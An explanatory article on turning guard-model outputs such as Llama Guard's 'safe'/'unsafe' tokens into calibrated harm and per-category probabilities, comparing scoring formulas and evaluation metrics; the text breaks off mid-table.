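# Reading harm-category probabilities from a prompted language model, as with Llama Guard

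## What does it mean to use a language model as a harm classifier?

A harm classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of text, such as a message to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, breaks a set of rules about harmful content. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to check users' messages, the main model's replies, or both, so that they can block a request for bomb-making instructions before the model answers it, or a harmful answer before the user sees it. Older moderation services, such as Jigsaw's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API, return a score for each category on a fixed list. With a language model, the operator instead writes the rules into the prompt, adds the conversation and asks for a verdict, which the model produces as text. The operator can then change the rules by editing the prompt, without training a new classifier.

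A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) to judge whether a prompt or a response breaks a safety policy. The policy is a harm taxonomy, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions. Meta released one such model, Llama Guard, in December 2023, and later developers have used it as a starting point or as a baseline. Its written verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", omits the probabilities the model computed for those two words.

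### From logits to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. A token with logit z_i therefore has probability p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Together, these probabilities form the next-token distribution, which sums to one.

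Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more. Suppose there were only four, and the model has just received a conversation and a request for a verdict:

| Token | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.696 |
| safe | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.256 |
| I | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.035 |
| Sorry | −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.013 |

To produce text, software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. If it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, the verdict here is "unsafe". The verdict would be the same if the probability of "unsafe" were 0.99, so the verdict alone doesn't show how close the two labels were. The tokens "I" and "Sorry" are not valid verdicts, and their combined probability of almost 5 percent is the off-label probability. The ratio of the probability of "unsafe"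 to that of "safe" depends only on the difference between their two logits, not on the logits of other tokens. A difference of 1 gives a ratio of e, or about 2.7.

### The Llama Guard prompt

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) builds the prompt from four parts, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full template. The prompt opens with the task, an instruction to check for unsafe content in the messages of either the "User" or the "Agent" (the chatbot). The harm taxonomy comes next, between two lines of capital letters that mark its beginning and end. Each category has a code, a name, a list of things the chatbot should not do and a list of things it can do. Under O3, Criminal Planning, the chatbot should not help people plan a theft or a kidnapping, but it can explain how crimes happen without giving enough detail to serve as a plan. These lists are important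 because they define what is allowed within a topic.

The conversation follows, between its own markers. The prompt ends with the output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories, separated by commas. A complete output is therefore either "safe" alone or something like "unsafe" with "O3" on the next line. Llama Guard's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, represents each verdict word as a single token, so the probabilities of the two words are easy to read.

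The choice of "User" or "Agent" in the task line determines whether the model classifies the prompt or the response. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under O3. Under the template, the conversation must omit the chatbot's reply when the model judges the user's message, and include both messages when it judges the reply, because the question supplies context. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 4, the newest version, adds that the verdict should cover only the last message of the chosen role.

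Filtering prompts stops harmful requests early, while filtering responses gives the chatbot a chance to handle them well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family, reports that in English, filtering prompts with Llama Guard 3 reduced violations by 76 percent but increased refusals of harmless requests by 95 percent. Filtering responses with the same model reduced violations by 75 percent and increased those refusals by 25 percent.

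Classification tasks also differ in the form of the answer. Binary classification has two possible answers, such as safe and unsafe. Multi-class classification has several, of which exactly one applies. In multi-label classification, any number of labels can apply at once, as when a threat against a religious group is both violent and hateful. Llama Guard gives a binary answer on its first line and a multi-label answer on its second. However, softmax gives the possible tokens at each step probabilities that sum to one, so each step is a multi-class choice. A guard model therefore writes a multi-label list through a series of multi-class choices, which makes category probabilities harder to interpret than the probability of "unsafe".

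### Why a probability, and how to measure one

A probability lets the operator choose how strict the classifier is by setting a threshold, whereas a label fixes the strictness in advance. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the August 2026 announcement of a newer guard model, gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. The tool's operator might block at 0.9 and the platform's operator at 0.2. Probabilities also rank items, so a review team with time for 200 conversations out of 10,000 can start with the most likely violations. The Llama Guard 3 model card, which Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reproduces, recommends taking such a score from the first output token and comparing it with a threshold.

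The other reason to read probabilities is that some evaluation metrics require them. Inan and colleagues wanted to compare Llama Guard with Microsoft's Azure content filter and GPT-4, but the filter returned only whole-number severity grades and GPT-4 returned only labels. They could not compute their main metric for either, so they used metrics that don't need probabilities.

An example helps explain the usual metrics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, and a guard model flags 120 conversations, 90 of which are harmful.

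- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 90 of 120, or 0.75.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the model flags: 90 of 100, or 0.90.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.82. It is high only when both are high.
- **False positive rate** is the share of benign items that the model flags by mistake: 30 of 900, or about 0.03.
- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, needs scores. An evaluator moves the threshold through its whole range, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. A perfect ranking gets 1.0, and random scores get roughly the share of harmful items in the test set.
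- **Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the conversations that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.8, about 80 percent turn out to be harmful.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Llama Guard 3 reached a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040 on Meta's English test of response classification. These figures imply that a little over 40 percent of the test items were harmful. The share may be very different in real traffic. If one conversation in a hundred were harmful and the model kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would raise about 9 correct flags and 40 false ones per thousand conversations, and precision would drop below 0.2. Precision, F1 and AUPRC from a benchmark therefore do not carry over to a product with a different share of harmful conversations.

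AUPRC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave AUPRC unchanged but ruin the calibration. Milder forms of this occur in real models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a comparison of guard models, found that Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC but did worse on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label.

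### How Meta built Llama Guard

Meta built Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of three sizes, mainly to keep it cheap to run. Inan and colleagues took the opening human messages from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had an internal Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find faults, then labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This gave 13,997 labelled prompts with their replies. Meta trained the model on three quarters of them, for about one pass over the data, and used the rest for evaluation.

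| Category | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 |
| Suicide and Self-Harm | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |

Criminal Planning accounts for 28 percent of the prompts in the data and self-harm for well under 1 percent, so the model had far fewer examples to learn from in some categories than in others. Each column adds up to 13,997, which suggests that every item received a single category. The guidelines support this, since they reserve Criminal Planning for content that fits none of the other five categories. Llama Guard's output format allows a list of several codes, but the model probably saw few or no such lists in training.

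Meta also altered the training prompts so that the model would follow the taxonomy it was given rather than one it had memorised. In some examples, Meta removed a random number of the categories that the conversation did not violate. In others, it removed all the violated categories and changed the correct answer to "safe". It also shuffled the category numbers between examples, so that O3 meant whichever category was third in that example's list.

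Because of this training, "unsafe" means only that the text violates at least one of the categories listed in the prompt. If the operator deletes the category on controlled substances, a recipe for an illegal drug should be classified as "safe". The training also lets the operator put a single category in the prompt and get a verdict for that category alone, which is called one-vs-all prompting.

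### From Llama Guard to Qwen3Guard

Meta changed both the base model and the taxonomy in later versions of Llama Guard. Llama Guard 2 was built on Llama 3 8B (*ExpGuard*, 2026) and had eleven categories instead of six, by the count in *R-Judge* (2024). Llama Guard 3 followed in July 2024, covering eight languages and fourteen categories, of which thirteen came from a taxonomy by the industry consortium MLCommons and one covered abuse of code interpreters. Llama Guard 4, released on 29 April 2025, kept the fourteen categories and added support for several images in one prompt. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, Meta made this 12-billion-parameter model by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a larger general-purpose model, and training the result for safety classification. On 23 September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen,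 2025). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 1.19 million training samples, about 85 times as many as in Meta's first dataset, and coverage of 119 languages and dialects. Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. A separate version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has a trained classification output that scores a reply token by token while the chatbot is still writing it.

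Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard appear to be the current versions of their lines as of December 2026. Meta still describes Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model, and *PGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper from November, compares against both models. Other developers have released newer guard models. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) presents Mistral AI's 3-billion-parameter model, which takes a single yes-or-no question about a text or image and returns a score computed from the logits of "yes" and "no". It is still unusual for a guard model to be designed to output token probabilities. Of the eleven guard models in the paper's comparison, only Shieldstral and Google's two ShieldGemma models return a score. The other eight return a label, two of them after a written chain of reasoning.

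## How is an "unsafe" score read from a single token?

Anyone who can run a guard model can read a score from its next-token distribution, without further training. One pass through the model is enough:

1. Fill in the prompt template with the taxonomy and the conversation, and stop where the verdict should begin.
2. Run the model and take the logits at the last position. Models return logits for every position in the prompt, but only the last set is about the next token.
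3. Apply softmax over the whole vocabulary.
4. Pick out the probabilities of the label tokens. For Llama Guard these are "safe" and "unsafe".

*How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a Hugging Face discussion started by the user ctdfuji, reports some actual probabilities. When a chatbot told a user who was feeling low to go to a bar and get wasted, the probability of "unsafe" was 0.9747. When it explained how to kill a process in Linux, the probability of "safe" was 0.9998. The discussion also shows how step 4 can go wrong. The printed output lists "unsafe" as token number 39257, but the code in a later reply reads token 39527. That code would run without an error and return the probability of an unrelated token, so looking up the number with the tokenizer is safer.

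### Four formulas for the score

Developers combine the label probabilities in at least four ways. The simplest is to use the raw probability of "unsafe". The Llama Guard 3 model card on Microsoft's site recommends this, but the instruction is loosely worded. Taken literally, it would use the probability of the first token, whatever that token is, as the probability of "unsafe", which would give the harmless Linux explanation a score of 0.9998. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for a local linguistic context, uses first-token scores to compute AUPRC.

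A second option is the renormalised probability, P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)). *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses it for an open-source guardrail platform. The softmax denominator cancels, so the score equals 1 / (1 + e^−(z_unsafe − z_safe)).

*ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's guard models, asks whether a text violates a policy and uses the answers "Yes" and "No". Its formula adds two adjustable parameters, a temperature T and a smoothing term α:

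(e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood of a token, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability.

IBM's guard models also answer "Yes" or "No", but Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024, *Granite Guardian*) compute the score from more than two tokens. They take the 20 most probable tokens, convert them to lower case and strip the spaces. They then add up the probabilities of the tokens that contain "yes", do the same for "no", and divide the "yes" total by the sum of both totals.

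To compare the formulas, suppose that "Yes" means unsafe and that the vocabulary has only six tokens:

| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.0 | 0.466 |
| No | 2.0 | 0.172 |
| I | 2.0 | 0.172 |
| no | 1.5 | 0.104 |
| yes | 1.0 | 0.063 |
| Sorry | 0.0 | 0.023 |

| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.466 | 0.47 |
| Renormalised over "Yes" and "No" | 0.466 / (0.466 + 0.172) | 0.73 |
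| ShieldGemma, T = 1, α = 0 | the same | 0.73 |
| ShieldGemma, T = 2, α = 0 | √0.466 / (√0.466 + √0.172) | 0.62 |
| ShieldGemma, T = 1, α = 0.1 | (0.466 + 0.1) / (0.466 + 0.172 + 0.2) | 0.68 |
| Granite Guardian | (0.466 + 0.063) / (0.466 + 0.063 + 0.172 + 0.104) | 0.66 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the raw formula would let this conversation through even though "Yes" is the most probable token, while the other three formulas would block it. The raw score equals the renormalised score times one minus the off-label probability, which is the total probability of every token except "Yes" and "No". Here the off-label probability is 0.362, so the raw score is 0.731 × 0.638 = 0.466.

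The probability given to tokens other than "safe" and "unsafe" varies between conversations, so the choice of formula can also change their ranking. Suppose one conversation gets 0.45 for "unsafe" and 0.05 for "safe", and another gets 0.55 and 0.45. The raw probability of "unsafe" ranks the second conversation higher (0.55 against 0.45), but renormalising over the two labels ranks the first higher (0.90 against 0.55).

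When ShieldGemma's smoothing term α is zero, its temperature T doesn't affect the ranking of scores and only moves them towards or away from 0.5. The smoothing term has more effect, because it outweighs the label probabilities when both are low. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" has 0.01, the renormalised score is 0.67, which is fairly high given that the two labels together hold only 3 percent of the probability. Setting α to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.52. For the results in *ShieldGemma*, Google set T to 1 and α to 0, so those scores are ordinary renormalised probabilities.

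Granite Guardian's formula counts probability that the two-token formulas treat as off-label. In the example, lower-case "no" is more probable than lower-case "yes", so the score drops from 0.73 to 0.66. But because the formula matches parts of words, it would also wrongly count "not", "now" and "know" towards "No" if they were in the top 20. Requiring the whole token to match after lower-casing and stripping would avoid this.

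For a fine-tuned guard model with the right template, the choice of formula should rarely matter. In the two Llama Guard examples above, the off-label probability was at most 0.0253 and 0.0002 respectively. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study of both fine-tuned and general-purpose models, also found that the label probabilities typically summed to almost 1 before normalisation. The off-label probability is still worth recording alongside the score, mainly as a warning, because a large value may mean that the template is wrong, the model is starting a refusal with "I" or "Sorry", or the label comes later in the output.

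### Where the label must sit

The method works only if the label is the next token. Llama Guard 3 starts its output with two line breaks, so its first token is the same whether the verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". *Tutorial*, a guide by the Hugging Face user LuisVasquezBSC to using the model as a classifier, adds the line breaks to the end of the prompt so that the next token is the verdict. On the Linux example, this gave an "unsafe" probability of 0.00004.

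Adding a prefix is legitimate if the model would have written it anyway. The probability that the model writes the prefix and then "unsafe" is the probability of the prefix times the probability of "unsafe" given the prefix. When the probability of the prefix is close to 1, supplying it hardly changes the "unsafe" score.

The same method works with general-purpose models. Chegini and colleagues asked for answers in JSON, a structured text format. They filled in the answer up to the quotation mark before the label, then read the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe". ShieldGemma doesn't need this step because its prompt requires the answer to start with "Yes" or "No", with any explanation afterwards.

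Qwen3Guard's output begins with a line such as "Safety: Unsafe", so the first token belongs to the word "Safety" whatever the conversation contains. An operator can get a score by adding "Safety:" to the prompt, because the next token then begins one of the model's three verdicts. If "Safe" gets 0.55, "Controversial" 0.30 and "Unsafe" 0.15, an operator who wants to block controversial content can use 0.45, the sum of the last two, as the score, and one who doesn't can use 0.15. Wang and Li argue that the output format rules out thresholds, because the first-token logits are not meaningful and the model returns only text. They are right about the first token, but a threshold can be applied to the score from the token after "Safety:".

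Any decision with a threshold jumps from "safe" to "unsafe", so its derivative with respect to the logits is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump. The score before the threshold does have a derivative, both in Wang and Li's model and in Qwen3Guard. Wang and Li are therefore wrong to argue that their own model's decision has a non-zero derivative while Qwen3Guard's has none.

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, normalised the probabilities of the first tokens of Qwen3Guard's three labels. From these they computed a score for each of the two modes in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*: strict, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose, which doesn't. With a threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of safe responses, the strict score caught 66.3 percent of harmful ones, and Shieldstral, which Mistral AI designed to return a score, caught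 65.7 percent. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average AUPRC of 0.941 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The model's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.138, compared with 0.095 for Llama Guard 3.

Tokenization can still make the score wrong in two ways. If a label consists of several tokens, checking the first one is enough only if no other label starts with it. A word with a space in front is also usually a different token from the same word without one, so a stray space at the end of the prefix can shift probability to tokens that the code doesn't check.

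### Limited access to log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can see the full probability distribution over the next token, but commercial APIs often return only part of it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, used an API that returns log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens.

If a label is missing from the list of most probable tokens, its probability is above zero but no higher than that of the last token listed. For example, if the list stops at the twentieth token, which has a probability of 0.0001, a missing "unsafe" has at most that probability. This bound is enough to classify the conversation at a threshold of 0.5, but it leaves many harmless conversations tied at the bottom of the ranking. Ties at the top, where "safe" is the missing label, are more serious because a strict threshold has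 to separate conversations that all score close to 1.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on long-term memory in AI agents, has sensible rules for these cases. Its scoring code requires the top 100 log-probabilities and rejects the request if the server can't supply them. If neither label is on the list, the code excludes the item and counts it as an error instead of giving it a middling score. If only one label is on the list, the code keeps the item's score but counts the item separately.

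Some APIs provide no usable log-probabilities. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, a study of moral values in text, computed renormalised scores for every model except DeepSeek-V3, because its official API didn't fully support log-probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026), on estimating whether a guardrail's verdict is correct, left prompted models out of its calibration results for a similar reason. Access can also change. Inan and colleagues had only labels from GPT-4 in 2023, but a year later Google's ShieldGemma team obtained the log-probability of GPT-4's first token through OpenAI's API. They used it to compute GPT-4's AUPRC, which was 0.847 on their own test prompts.

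Without log-probabilities, an operator can sample the verdict many times and use the share of "unsafe" answers as the score. This is slow and crude. If the true probability is 0.02, twenty runs will all return "safe" about two thirds of the time. The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, but Chegini and colleagues found this much worse than token probabilities when false positives had to be rare. On several datasets, stated confidence had a true positive rate of zero at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

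### Models that reason before the verdict

Some newer guard models write out a chain of reasoning first, and the verdict token then depends on that reasoning as well as on the conversation. If x is the conversation and c is one chain, the verdict token gives P(unsafe | x, c). The model's overall probability of "unsafe" is an average over all the chains it might have written:

P(unsafe | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(unsafe | x, c)

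Sampling several chains and averaging their scores approximates this sum but is slow. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) measured GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard model for text and images, at about 238 tokens and ten seconds per verdict. Ten chains run one after another would take more than a minute and a half.

Averaging the verdicts from several chains might not help much either. Na sampled five chains per input and found that two chains for the same input gave different verdicts 2.5 percent of the time for text and 7.8 percent of the time for images. The 2.5 percent rate would result if 5 percent of text inputs had a 50 percent chance of either verdict and the rest always got the same one, so most text inputs would have an average close to 0 or 1.

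Scores from single chains are even more extreme. In Na's test, 99.8 percent of them were at 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na tested just one reasoning guard model, and did so to support a rival design without reasoning. However, Chegini and colleagues found the same problem in a more direct comparison, in which they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a safety classifier and tested it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent it cut recall from 40.0 to 13.8 percent.

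To find out why, they stopped the reasoning after each token and read the label probabilities at that point. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9 to 99 percent as the reasoning went on. Average scores for other false positives rose in the same way. The model's mistakes ended up with scores as extreme as those of its correct verdicts, so no threshold could separate them well.

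Results for 2026 models are more mixed. Ovalle and colleagues computed renormalised verdict scores for several open models and set each threshold to flag at most 5 percent of safe items. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is OpenAI's open guard model, and the last three models in the table are general-purpose. The Qwen3Guard figures average its strict and loose modes.

| Model and reasoning effort | Tokens written | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
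|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (no reasoning) | 1 | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (no reasoning) | 12 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, low | 146 | 40.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, high | 1,758 | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, low | 20 | 41.2% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, maximum | 930 | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 50 | 334 | 55.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 100 | 627 | 46.6% | 31.0% |
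| Qwen3.8-27B, low | 554 | 70.6% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, extra high | 766 | 66.1% | 39.5% |

The two guard models that don't reason did best on responses, but several reasoning models beat them on requests. More reasoning made DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 worse and the other two better, although the GPT-OSS-Safeguard runs also differed in serving software. Reasoning therefore doesn't always reduce detection at a strict threshold.

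When scores are extreme, the share of harmful requests caught depends heavily on the limit set for flagging safe ones. At its highest effort, DeepSeek caught 87.3 percent of harmful requests when it could flag 10 percent of safe ones, but only 46.6 percent when the limit was 5 percent. Its written verdicts flagged 8.6 percent of safe requests, so meeting the 5 percent limit meant discarding "unsafe" verdicts with scores near 1, many of which were correct.

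For this reason, *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model to reason only when it helps, does not base the training reward on the decision token's probability. The reward depends instead on whether the verdict is right with reasoning and wrong without it, a comparison that still works when the probabilities are extreme.

Operators who need a score from an existing reasoning model can skip the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer, as Chegini and colleagues did. They also found that combining the scores with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of both. Storing the difference between the two logits instead of a rounded probability also helps. Scores of 0.99999 and 0.9999999 both round to 1.000, but their logit differences are about 11.5 and 16.1.

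## How are separate probabilities for each harm category obtained?

Operators often need to know what kind of harm a conversation contains, which the probability of "unsafe" doesn't show. For example, they may want to show a helpline to someone who writes about suicide but only refuse a request for pirated software. They can get a probability for each category in three ways: ask the model for a single token that names one category, score the list of categories that a model like Llama Guard writes after "unsafe", or run the model once per category. The numbers mean different things, so 0.4 for hate speech from one method isn't equivalent to 0.4 from another.

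### Asking for a single category

In this method, the prompt assigns one token to each harm category and another to "benign", and asks the model to pick one. The operator runs the model once and renormalises the probabilities of these tokens so that they sum to one. Each result is the probability that the model would give that class as its only answer, assuming it answers with one of these tokens.

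*SALSA* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken, 2025) applies the method to general text classification and also fine-tunes the model to raise the probability of the correct class. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, the fine-tuned model was 71.8 percent accurate, compared with 70.4 percent for the best earlier system and 51.5 percent for a language model that answered freely, without examples.

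Digits can serve as class tokens, but they can also occur in the conversation, and many tokenizers split a number like 100 into several tokens. Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026), in *Koa-decision*, a Salesforce paper on fast classification, reserve up to 500 special tokens instead. They shuffle which token stands for which class between training examples, much as Meta shuffled Llama Guard's category numbers, and found that models trained without shuffling failed on new assignments. Each answer takes one decoding step however many classes there are, though a longer list of categories takes the model longer to read. On three tasks with very different classes, the median response times were about 0.53 seconds, within 3 milliseconds of each other.

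Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model whose first output token gives the predicted category, out of 28 built-in risk categories. The model can then write an explanation. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the system blocks a text if the top category's probability reaches its threshold. The 8-billion-parameter version had the best average F1 in Alibaba's comparison on ten prompt benchmarks, at 82.8 percent against 73.6 percent for Llama Guard 3.

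However, the blocking rule can miss harmful text when the probability is split between two categories. Suppose a reply gets 0.45 for threats, 0.45 for cyberbullying and 0.10 for safe. The system would let this reply through at the threshold of 0.8 that Alibaba used for all responses in its tests, even though the harmful categories total 0.90. Adding up the harmful probabilities before applying the threshold would fix this.

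Categories compete for probability even when several apply, and the split is usually very uneven. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama 3 models write lists of labels, such as the emotions in a tweet. When the 70-billion-parameter chat version wrote its first label, it usually gave that label a probability near 1 and all others a probability near 0, including labels that it wrote later in the list. A category may therefore score low only because the model put another one first.

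One possible fix is to compare each category with "benign" alone. If violence has 0.95, hate 0.04 and benign 0.01, the score for hate becomes 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. Ma and colleagues tried this, and the labels were worse than those the model wrote out itself, with an F1 of 0.27 against 0.39 on one emotion dataset. The comparison probably raises too many scores. A category with probability 0.002 would score 0.67 if "benign" had 0.001.

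Dai and colleagues suggest instead training the model to divide its probability among all the categories that apply. They don't give the exact training target or the rule for selecting labels. If the model divided the probability evenly, each category would get 0.5 for a text that violates two categories and 0.25 for a text that violates four, so a fixed threshold would be hard to choose.

### Scoring a written list

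Llama Guard can output several categories because it generates a list. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) compares three ways of scoring the categories in such a list. In the formulas below, X is the prompt, t_1, t_2 and so on are the output tokens, and c is a category code at position j.

- **Conditional probability** is the probability of the code at the point where the model writes it, given everything before it: P(t_j = c | X, t_1, …, t_(j−1)).
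- **Joint probability** is the probability of the whole output up to and including the code: P(t_1 | X) × P(t_2 | X, t_1) × … × P(t_j | X, t_1, …, t_(j−1)).
- **Marginal probability** is the total probability of all possible outputs that contain the code: P(c | X) = Σ P(T | X), where the sum runs over every complete output T with c in it. This is the inclusion probability, the probability that the category appears anywhere in the model's list.

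Suppose Llama Guard 3 judges a threat against a religious group. The relevant codes are S1 for violent crimes, S2 for non-violent crimes and S10 for hate, and for now each code counts as one token. Only six outputs are possible:

| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| unsafe: S1 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.252 |
| unsafe: S1, S10 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.378 |
| unsafe: S10 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.090 |
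| unsafe: S10, S1 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.090 |
| unsafe: S2 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.0 | 0.090 |

In each "unsafe" row, the three factors are the probability of "unsafe", the probability of the first code, and the probability of stopping there or adding a comma and a second code. Greedy decoding writes "unsafe" with S1 and S10, which gives these scores:

| Category | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
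| S1 (violent crimes) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| S10 (hate) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| S2 (non-violent crimes) | none | none | 0.09 |

The conditional probability of S10 is 1.00 because the model has already written "S1" and a comma, and in this example only S10 can follow. Hate (S10) therefore has a higher conditional score than violence (S1), even though the model includes violence more often. The conditional scores also leave out the probability of the "unsafe" verdict, so they would be the same if that probability were only 0.51.

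Joint probability includes the verdict, but it never rises as the list gets longer, so the third category listed can't have a higher joint probability than the first, however clearly the text violates the third. Neither method gives a score to S2, which isn't in the written list.

Marginal probability doesn't depend on where a category appears in the written list, and it also covers categories the list omits. The three marginal scores sum to 1.37, which is possible because one output can contain several categories. Each score measures how likely the model is to write a category, which isn't quite the same as how likely the text is to violate it. For example, the first Llama Guard was probably trained on few or no lists of several codes, so it may give a real second violation a low marginal probability.

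A simpler alternative is the first-category probability, the probability that a category is first in the list. In the example, it is 0.63 for S1, 0.18 for S10 and 0.09 for S2. SISL's *Llamaguard*, the documentation of a scoring tool for Llama Guard 3, includes code that calculates it. The code appends "unsafe" and a category code to the prompt, runs the model and multiplies the probabilities of the appended tokens. For the claim that ibuprofen is great against any sort of illness, it returned 0.91 for S6 (specialised advice) and 0.0002 for S7 (privacy). For a sentence that disclosed a credit card number, it returned 0.0007 for S6 and 0.996 for S7.

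The documentation describes these scores as the likelihood that the content is unsafe in the chosen category. This description is too broad because a text that violates both S1 and S7 would get a low S7 score whenever the model writes S1 first. The code also runs the model separately for each category, although a single run on a prompt that ends with "unsafe", a line break and "S" gives the probabilities of all fourteen numbers.

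### How the search for marginal probabilities works

Computing a marginal probability exactly would mean checking every possible output. With fourteen categories there are 14 lists of one code, 182 ordered lists of two and 2,184 of three, before counting any badly formatted outputs. Praharaj and Kasundra therefore search only the more likely outputs:

1. Start from the prompt with a path probability of 1.
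2. Run the model and keep the most probable next tokens, up to a cumulative probability such as 0.99. This is called top-p filtering.
3. Add each of these tokens to the path in turn, and multiply the path probability by the token's probability.
4. If the text now ends with a category code, add the path probability to that category's total.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each new path. Stop when the model ends its output, when the path reaches a maximum number of tokens, or when its probability falls below 0.0000001.

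In the example, the search first reaches S1 as the first code and adds 0.63 to the total for S1. It continues to S10 and adds 0.378 to the total for S10. It then goes back and tries S10 as the first code, which adds 0.18 and brings S10 to 0.558. From there it reaches S1 again and adds 0.09, which brings S1 to 0.72. These two totals are the marginal probabilities from the table. The search can add a path's probability as soon as it reaches a code, because that probability already equals the total probability of all outputs that begin with that path.

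The shortcuts discard some probability, so the totals are normally a little too low. The most drastic shortcut ignores all other next tokens when the end-of-output token has a probability above 0.7. If the model stopped after S1 with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.4, the search would not continue from S1 to S10, and S10 would get 0.18 instead of 0.34.

Top-p filtering has a similar effect on harmless conversations. When "safe" has a probability above 0.99, the search keeps only that token, so every category gets a score of zero. An operator who wants to rank these conversations, or to use a threshold below 0.01, needs a higher cutoff.

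The totals can also be too high if the model repeats itself. Ma and colleagues saw smaller models write the same label twice in a row in a few cases, and the search would count both. The search also double-counts if the end-of-output token is hidden in the decoded text, because the text still ends with the last code after the model has stopped.

### Results for Llama Guard

Praharaj and Kasundra tested the three scores on about 2,300 synthetic items and on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They report F1 and AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A category's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen item in that category gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item outside it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

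| Model | Method | Synthetic F1 | Synthetic AUC | BeaverTails F1 | BeaverTails AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Written list | 0.644 | – | 0.430 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | Conditional | 0.644 | 0.756 | 0.430 | 0.649 |
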